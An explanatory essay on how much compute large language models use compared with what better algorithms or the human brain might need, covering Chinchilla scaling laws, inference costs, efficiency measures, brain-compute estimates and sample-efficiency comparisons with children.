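# The compute inefficiency of large language models and the room for better algorithms

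## What does it mean to call a language model compute-inefficient?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). By adding one token after another, it can answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Building one takes a great deal of arithmetic, which engineers measure in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022 and that researchers still use for comparison, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need about 19,000 years to do that much arithmetic.

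Many AI researchers believe that large language models use far more computation, or "compute", than their abilities require, and that better algorithms could produce the same abilities with much less. Views on the possible savings range from little to many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Developers have called models "compute-optimal" since 2022, and a model can fit that description while using many times more compute than a better method would need.

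### Where the operations go

A model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. At the start of training they are random. The training program feeds the model some text and computes the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it. Large models go through this for trillions of tokens.

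The cost follows almost directly. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. As *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains, the program has to compute gradients for the weights and for the inputs to each layer. That makes 6N per token, and training on D tokens takes

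C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Running the trained model, called inference, needs no backward pass and takes about 2N floating-point operations per token read or written. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) counted compute this way, and most later work has done the same.

In "mixture of experts" models, only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and N in both formulas counts only those. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, so a token takes about 64 billion FLOP rather than two trillion. The formulas also leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Attention hardly matters on short texts, but for a model of Chinchilla's shape (80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide), the formula in *CWM* implies that it takes as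 much compute as everything else combined on texts of about 107,000 tokens. 6ND also covers only pre-training, the main training run on text. Developers now add further stages, such as reinforcement learning, and publish too little about the compute these use for anyone to work out a reliable trend, according to Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI (2026).

### The Chinchilla law

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

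Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. The middle term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the last term is the added loss from training on only D tokens. Under a fixed compute budget, reducing one of these increases the other. To keep the total as low as possible as the budget increases, parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

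The constants that they published were wrong, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered. They read 240 data points off the colours of a published figure, refitted the formula and got clearly different values. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. A lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed the cause: the fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so it stopped too early. Rounding in the printed values made things worse. The corrected law is

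L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods in the original paper. The decimals flatter it somewhat (the standard error on the 2085 is about 1293). Rival formulas exist too. *Skaling* (2026) offers one that roughly halves Chinchilla's error within the fitted range on one large collection of runs, though far outside that range it does barely better.

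DeepMind also tested the advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the new split between parameters and text gave large models of the time a two- to fourfold saving in compute.

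### One budget, two models

Suppose a developer with Chinchilla's compute budget also considers a much smaller model. Both columns below use the corrected law and the two compute formulas.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 12.25 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | about 1,530 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP |
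| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.0815 | 0.1733 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0340 |
| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 2.024 |
| Inference per token (2N) | 140 billion FLOP | 16 billion FLOP |
| Inference for 500 tokens | 7 × 10¹³ FLOP | 8 × 10¹² FLOP |

The larger model has the lower loss. The gap is 0.05, which means that the smaller model's typical (geometric average) probability on the right token is 13.2% rather than 13.9%. Gaps this small can accompany sizable differences in benchmark scores. The same formula puts Gopher's loss at about 2.000, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's, and Gopher scored more than seven points lower on MMLU.

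Under the corrected law, a model with about 33 billion parameters trained on about 620 billion tokens would reach a loss of 2.024 using 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore took nearly five times as much compute to train as that loss required. But it needs less than an eighth as much compute per answer as the 70-billion-parameter model, and about a quarter as much as the 33-billion-parameter one. Compared with the 33-billion-parameter model, its savings in use make up for the extra training compute after about 9.5 trillion tokens, which takes about two and a half years at ten billion tokens a day.

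These figures probably make the small model look better than it is. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. Loss kept falling across the whole range, but more slowly than predicted by a law fitted only to ordinary ratios. Hoffmann and colleagues had hardly gone beyond 100 tokens per parameter, so 1,530 is a long extrapolation from their data.

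### Counting the cost of use

The ratio of 20, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, is the best one only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people has a different sum to minimise. Sardana and colleagues wrote it down: hold the loss fixed, and choose N and D to make

6 × N × D(training) + 2 × N × D(inference)

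as small as possible. With little use, the Chinchilla split is still about right. With heavy use, smaller models and more text win. For a model of the quality of a Chinchilla-style 13-billion-parameter one that will handle two trillion tokens in its lifetime, they found that training 7 billion parameters for longer saves 17% of the total. For 30-billion quality and ten trillion tokens, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, and the saving is 28%. The developer has to guess the demand before training begins, which is a real weakness of the method.

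Allowing a model many attempts at a problem shifts the optimum further towards small models trained on more data. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, and gave each model the same inference budget, so that a smaller model got more attempts. They forecast that the best models would be much smaller and trained far past 20 tokens per parameter. When they trained such models to check the forecast, these did better than the Chinchilla-style ones. The evidence comes from models below a billion parameters on eight simple tasks, and it is most relevant to problems where someone can recognise a right answer among wrong ones.

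Developers have moved the same way. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, 214 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 of April 2024 and 484 per active parameter for Kimi K2. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio in models that anyone can download grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025. By the Chinchilla rule, these models waste training compute. Their makers accept that because small models are cheap to run and fit into less memory.

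### The least that any method would need

Both calculations so far take the method as given. The five constants in the Chinchilla law were fitted to one kind of model, trained in one way on one body of text, and the law gives the best split of a compute budget for that method. It doesn't show whether a different method would reach the same loss with a tenth or a thousandth of the compute.

A model can be compute-optimal in the sense that Chinchilla is and still waste most of its operations compared with a better design. Before the transformer, the design behind all the models above, language models were often LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and made each compute-optimal by giving it its own best split between parameters and data.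 The LSTM still needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach one level of loss, and 29 times to reach a lower one. Today's transformers may be similarly inefficient compared with a design that nobody has invented yet.

The most important claim behind calling language models compute-inefficient is that present methods use far more compute than the least any possible method would need. This is much harder to test than a claim about how to split compute between parameters and tokens, because nobody has a formula for that minimum. For a task like sorting a list, computer scientists can work out how the number of steps grows with the length of the list and compare algorithms on paper. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explain why this is impractical for neural networks, which give approximate answers to problems whose difficulty has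 no clear measure. Researchers can instead compare methods with each other and look for outside benchmarks such as the brain. Comparing two methods can show that one was wasteful, but it cannot rule out that its successor is wasteful too.

### Measuring a better method

Such comparisons usually use the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The method compares two models trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one with the improvement. If the old method would need an estimated compute C′ to match the improved model's performance, the gain is C′/C.

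With Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, the old method reaches a loss of 1.974. A new method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 at every scale would reach the same loss with 1.96 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer spends the whole budget on the new method, the model will be as good as one trained by the old method with three times the budget, or about 1.76 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The corrected law predicts a loss of 1.946 for this model. Its effective compute is 1.76 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the physical compute multiplied by the gain. Hernandez and Brown did the same multiplication for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency, measured on image recognition, had grown about 25-fold, so effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold.

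A single multiplier is an incomplete measure of efficiency, because the gain depends on the test and can also depend on scale. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 times at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. The LSTM figures suggest that gains can vary with scale, and for this reason Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives an invented example in which the same change is worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵. In that case, the claim that "methods are now 1,000 times more efficient" would be true for a large laboratory but not for a student with one graphics card.

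### Cheaper copies and new abilities

A developer can use a threefold gain in compute efficiency to get the same model with a third of the compute, or a better model with the same compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect lets more people build what only the richest laboratories could build before. The performance effect helps all developers, so the richest laboratories can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

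The LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of progress, which need not move at the same speed. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed for an ability that some model already has, while frontier progress uses better algorithms to produce abilities that no model had. Catch-up is easy to observe from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires guessing how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it. For example, Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an early game-playing system to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, might have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more.

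Later developers also have help that the first ones lacked. They know that the result is possible, and they can train on the outputs of the model that achieved it first, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT while using about 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT itself. This hardly matters to someone who wants a capable model on a laptop, since someone else has already trained the large model. But it makes a distilled model's low training compute much weaker evidence that the same abilities could be learned from scratch with so little compute.

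## Does the human brain show that far less computation would do?

People learn to talk, read, write software and do research with plenty of help from teachers and books, but without a larger model to copy from. The brain has therefore become the usual outside benchmark for how much computation learning takes. Researchers estimate how many operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does, multiply by the number of seconds a person spends growing up, and compare the result with the training compute of a strong language model. If the model used far more, then a method that needs far less exists, because brains use one.

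The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the disagreement is about what goes into it.

### How much computing a brain does

Most versions of the argument start from a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He consulted more than 30 experts and summarised his findings in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*.

Carlsmith mainly counted signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, cells that send each other electrical pulses called spikes, and they connect at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. He thought an average neuron most plausibly fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives 10¹³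 to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He judged that learning would plausibly fit within the same range and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower, would add little.

Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

One of Carlsmith's cross-checks gave a higher estimate. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and scaling from the retina to the whole brain multiplies this by between a thousand and a million, giving 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith took this as weak evidence that his main range was too low, but the networks may use more computation than the task requires. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier estimated the retina's computation at only 10⁹ calculations a second, though he assumed that it only detects edges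 and motion.

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computation to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that this many bricks are enough for a bridge, but not how few would do. An overestimate of the brain's computation wouldn't undermine the argument that language models waste computation, since it would only make them look better by comparison, but an underestimate would.

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, which is the usual figure for a human lifetime of learning.

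### Models measured in human lifetimes

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The training compute for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, has to be estimated roughly from the hardware. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that 3.7 million GPUs of a recent type would do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. At that rate, 100,000 of them would do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time.

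The 100 days are a guess for Astra, but the result is close to the trend. Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate gives about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
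| Chinchilla (2022) | 6 × 10²³ | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), if the run took 100 days | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1,400 |

(The figures for GPT-3, Chinchilla and Kimi K2 cover pre-training only.)

The size of the gap depends on which model one treats as equal to a person. Chinchilla's training used less compute than a 32-year-old's brain has used, and the model could recall more facts than any 32-year-old but do much less with them. Kimi K2 took about three lifetimes' worth of compute, and the largest models took hundreds or more. Whether the largest models have caught up with people is a matter of opinion, even at OpenAI. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed it had reached AGI (artificial general intelligence) but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The largest models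 also cover more languages and sciences than any one person, so some of their extra compute went into things that no human learns.

Uncertainty about the brain changes the answer even more. If the brain needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4's training used 50,000 times as much. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the ratio is five. The estimates of training compute are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's *AI Models*, those labeled "confident" are accurate to within a factor of 3, and those labeled "speculative" to within a factor of 30. For the largest models, a fair central estimate is about a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime, with perhaps two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction.

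### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025) uses the same comparison to estimate that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude in total, possibly more. Forethought warns that the paper is a rough research note.

Five of the twelve orders of magnitude come from a comparison with the human lifetime. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 in training compute by the same factor that GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which meant a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. It also assumed that each of the model's computations would be about as useful as one of a human's. Such a model would have used 100,000 human lifetimes of compute to reach the level a person reaches with one.

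The other seven orders of magnitude come from ways to improve on the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and the quality of what they learn from could be much higher. Brains have to satisfy physical constraints that computers don't, and evolution found their design by blind search. Some people also learn far better than others, which suggests that the average brain is not near a limit. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden (2025) that these improvements add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

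GPT-6 now exists, and OpenAI probably trained it with something closer to 10²⁷ FLOP than to 10²⁹. The sum with 2026 figures looks like this:

| | Forethought's assumption | GPT-6 Astra (rough) | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Orders of magnitude above a human lifetime | 5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Further room beyond the brain | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
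| Total | 9 to 15 | 7 to 13 | 7 to 13 |
| Midpoint | 12 | 10 | 10 |

So about two of the twelve orders of magnitude disappear because OpenAI used less compute than Forethought expected. The figure of five was partly a forecast of compute budgets, which is an odd feature of this way of counting. If developers keep using five times as much compute each year, the gap to the human lifetime will widen by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, even though the least compute needed to produce a human-level system stays the same.

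If a lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP and 4 to 10 further orders of magnitude are available, then the minimum for producing a human-level system with an ideal method would be 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The graphics card in a good gaming computer of 2023 does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so it would take just over a second at the low end of that range and two weeks at the high end. The low end is hard to believe. By the 6ND formula, 10¹⁴ FLOP is enough for a model with four million parameters to read four million tokens, or a few dozen books. An ideal method need not obey that formula, but most of the ten remaining orders of magnitude rest on a judgement about how far the brain falls short of an ideal learner, which nobody has a way to measure.

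### A human-level AI on a gaming computer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a different claim, mainly about running a system rather than training it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% probability that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card at the time, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumes that people know how to build such an AI and have had about three years to make it efficient.

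Byrnes gets his figure for operations by lowering Carlsmith's. He thinks that 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better count than 10¹⁵ and that the low firing rate is more likely. That leaves at most 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses a second, and he allows one FLOP for each. He then argues that even this is too many, because it is the computation needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Someone who understood the brain's method could skip the neurons in the same way, and Byrnes would lower the figure by another factor of perhaps 100 for this, though he admits that he gives no justification for that number. He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

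Byrnes later added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. A program that imitated it perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but less exact imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

The other half of the argument is about memory. Byrnes guesses that around a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores the kind of information that a 2022 language model contained, such as grammar and general knowledge, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10¹¹ bits, or about 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount, which seems high to him, if anything. The total is equivalent to a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its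 memory, so it could read the cortex's estimated 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit on stored information to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his headline probabilities, but the change matters more than he allows. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit would not fit on the card. Even with enough memory, the card could read all the stored information only ten times a second. His best defence is that people use a small part of their memory at any moment, as anyone who has needed a hint to recall something knows, so the rest could be kept in slower storage.

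When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, 3,000 times his figure.

He also suggests that such an AI could learn from scratch on ordinary hardware, and in a 2025 essay he guessed that one gaming GPU would be enough for training too. His own upper bound doesn't support that guess. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a single RTX 4090 about 24 years. The unexplained factor of 100 would cut this to three months, so the claim about training depends on that factor much more than the claim about running does.

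### Sparse circuits on dense chips

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, agreed with Byrnes on 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second but objected to comparing that number directly with the speed of a graphics card (GPU). A GPU reaches its full speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, meaning that each neuron connects to few of the others, so a GPU running it as a dense grid has to process all the missing connections as zeros. Cannell estimated that this would take 10¹⁵ grid entries, updated 100 times a second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

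Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, is a separate problem. GPUs are fast when they fetch a parameter once and apply it to many inputs, as they do in a data centre that serves many users together. A single card running a single mind can't do this. Cannell estimated that each operation would then need about one byte from memory, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second in total. An RTX 4090 can deliver 10¹², so a brain-sized model would need 100 cards. He expected training to take about 1,000 GPUs, again because of memory. A computer engineer who works on inference chips allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses and estimated that the model would need 68 terabytes of memory, or almost a thousand data-centre GPUs.

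Byrnes responded that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests, so matching it would not take 68 terabytes of memory. Cannell replied that circuits that run efficiently are never compact. For example, a neural network can store a 3D scene in very little space but has to use all its parameters to look up a single point, while a larger index can find the point in a few steps. If the brain's extra synapses save computation in this way, a more compact version would need more operations.

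Byrnes doubts that they do. He suggests that ten neighbouring synapses may work together as one connection, and that whole groups of neurons may do a job that a GPU could do in a few clock cycles.

Nobody understands the brain's method well enough to say whether a programmer could rewrite it for dense arithmetic. Language models are some evidence for Byrnes's view, since they do much of what people do with language using dense arithmetic on ordinary GPUs. If Cannell's figure is right, people couldn't run such a system at home, but it would hardly slow down a laboratory's work, because a company can easily buy 100 graphics cards.

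The brain's energy use, about 20 watts, is weaker evidence about algorithms than it first appears. On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts current chips at about 10¹³, so the brain is only about five times as energy-efficient per operation. A training run uses far more energy than a brain does during childhood mainly because it performs far more operations.

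### Cheap to run, expensive to train

Language models compare much better with the brain when answering questions than when learning. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it writes 50 tokens a second, which is many times faster than people talk, it uses 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and equal to the bottom of his range. Kimi K2 would use about a third as much at the same speed.

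A model may generate many tokens before it answers a hard question, but 100,000 tokens from the 100-billion-parameter model take only 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, excluding attention. The brain would perform that many in 20 seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Byrnes compared GPT-3 with only the tenth of the cortex that he thinks does similar work. He estimated that this tenth runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s and assumed that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which comes to 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He put a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP and concluded that GPT-3 does ten times as much thinking per operation. By the formulas in the previous section, his figure covers only the forward pass, and both passes together take about 10¹² FLOP. The tenfold advantage therefore roughly holds for inference but falls to about threefold if learning is included.

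Inference may still become more efficient. Carlsmith estimated an amount of computation that would be enough, and the minimum may be far lower. But the apparent waste is in training, and the brain provides no evidence that today's models also waste computation when they run.

A brain uses no more computation when it is learning than when it isn't. As Byrnes points out, raising a child into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites a ratio of training computation to a year's work of several hundred million from the writer Holden Karnofsky, which Byrnes believes is an extrapolation from language models. The ratio can be much lower for actual models. For Kimi K2, writing 50 tokens a second without a break for a year, it is about 30,000, which is still 1,500 times the engineer's ratio.

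Most of this difference comes from the amount of text. Kimi K2 trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens, which would take nearly 10,000 years to process at 50 tokens a second. Children learn from a tiny fraction of that amount.

One explanation, which Byrnes credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that human lives are too short to give human brains enough training data for their size. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter and Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter applies, the brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take over a million years at 50 tokens a second. Lifetimes couldn't be that long, so evolution produced a very large learner that stops early. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because the brain's learning rules are probably too unlike a transformer's for the Chinchilla law to apply.

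If Shulman is right, the brain is a better model of how to learn from little data than of how to learn with little compute. Cannell reached a similar view from different numbers. He estimated that the brain's language areas use 10²² FLOP (10¹³ FLOP/s for a billion seconds), while GPT-3's training run used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 times as much. He called this fairly close, and suspected that the brain gives up some compute efficiency to learn from less data.

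### From an existence proof to a working method

The brain leaves little doubt that a physical system can reach human abilities within one lifetime of experience. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is even close to enough to match it, a learning method exists that needs far less computation than the largest training runs of 2026. The brain is less helpful as a guide to finding that method.

The 10²⁴ FLOP figure excludes the evolutionary search that produced the brain. Evolution worked on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and some people think it left behind something like a learning algorithm already trained on millions of lifetimes. If so, one lifetime shouldn't be compared with a training run that starts from random numbers. Byrnes mostly rejects this. He believes a small team could work out the inherited part by trial and error, and he has pointed out that the whole design has to fit in the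 genome. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, which is too little for a ready-made store of adult knowledge but plenty for a learning rule that researchers would struggle to guess.

Neuroscientists have long looked for such a rule without finding it. AI researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer that match it but don't beat it by much. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay took this to mean that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck could lie in the overall approach, as one would expect if a very different method were still undiscovered. The evidence so far is consistent with both readings.

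Byrnes expects the better method to arrive suddenly, perhaps from a small group. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in a reply to the same essay. He argued that incomplete and weaker versions of a much more powerful method will appear before the complete one, so he expects events to move more slowly than in the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. If he is right, the reduction in compute could still be as large as Byrnes thinks, but it would come gradually.

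The search is at least getting cheaper. Another reply to the essay put the cost of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps roughly the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, at about $200,000, and expected it to fall to around $30,000 in five years. A university group or small company can therefore begin to test learning methods using about that much computation, which only a handful of laboratories could afford when GPT-3 was new. The reply concluded that such considerations alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

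## Could models learn from far less data, and would that save computation?

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a LessWrong post, estimates that a child has encountered about 100 million words by age 12. Developers have trained recent open-weight models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 110,000 to 300,000 times as much text. By this count, people have far higher sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example.

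Training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. A model that could learn from a thousandth of the text would therefore not necessarily need a thousandth of the compute. Most known ways of getting more out of a text involve processing it many times, often with several models.

A lower figure for the gap, about a thousandfold, has been attributed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. It comes from a filmed conversation among the leaders of Google's Gemini project at the company's 2026 developer conference. The speaker compared the billion words a person might hear in a lifetime with the trillions a model reads. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes the comparison to Dean's colleague Noam Shazeer, but it also credits the same joke about twins to two different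 people, so it doesn't establish who made the comparison. The thousandfold figure was a round number given in conversation. With 15 to 40 trillion tokens, the same billion words give a ratio of 11,000 to 30,000.

### What people know before they start

The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of seeing, moving and watching other people. A neural network usually starts from random numbers. Once trained, it can learn quickly too. For instance, language models often pick up a new notation from one example.

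Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a game where players fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters, and they paid 120 people to play each version without instructions. With normal pictures, players took 1.8 minutes on average and died 3.3 times. They took 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, and 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks also hid where the objects were. The hardest version removed all these cues, along with any visual hint of what could be climbed or which things behaved alike. So many people gave up on it that the researchers had to raise the pay. Players took 20 minutes, died 40 times and moved almost at random.

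That game was too big for the learning program the researchers wanted to compare with people, so they used a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it with normal pictures and 6,500 without them, while the program needed about 4 million in both cases. Removing the familiar pictures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The remaining advantage may also come from prior knowledge, since the players still understood space, gravity and arrow keys, but the experiment can't separate that from a better way of learning.

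Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a car company's fleet data. But he argues that no known general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The response on LessWrong gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. That would be less total experience than a teenager has had, but far more driving, and nobody has tried it.

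Evolution may have done some of the preparation, but the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. The LessWrong post therefore focuses on traits that take little information to encode, such as curiosity. Rewards for novelty helped the program Agent57 beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some where points are very rare.

### Sensory data and blind children

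A child also sees, hears and touches. The LessWrong post estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the waking hours of 12 years. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, assuming four bits per token. By this estimate, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

Byrnes replied that people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as intelligent as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. He believes that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, though he said he hadn't checked the figure. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received at most 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventh of what the text collection holds, and the volume of sensory data can't explain how well people learn. But the post's guess is that the other senses might double the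 total, in which case a blind child would receive as much data as a sighted child gets from vision.

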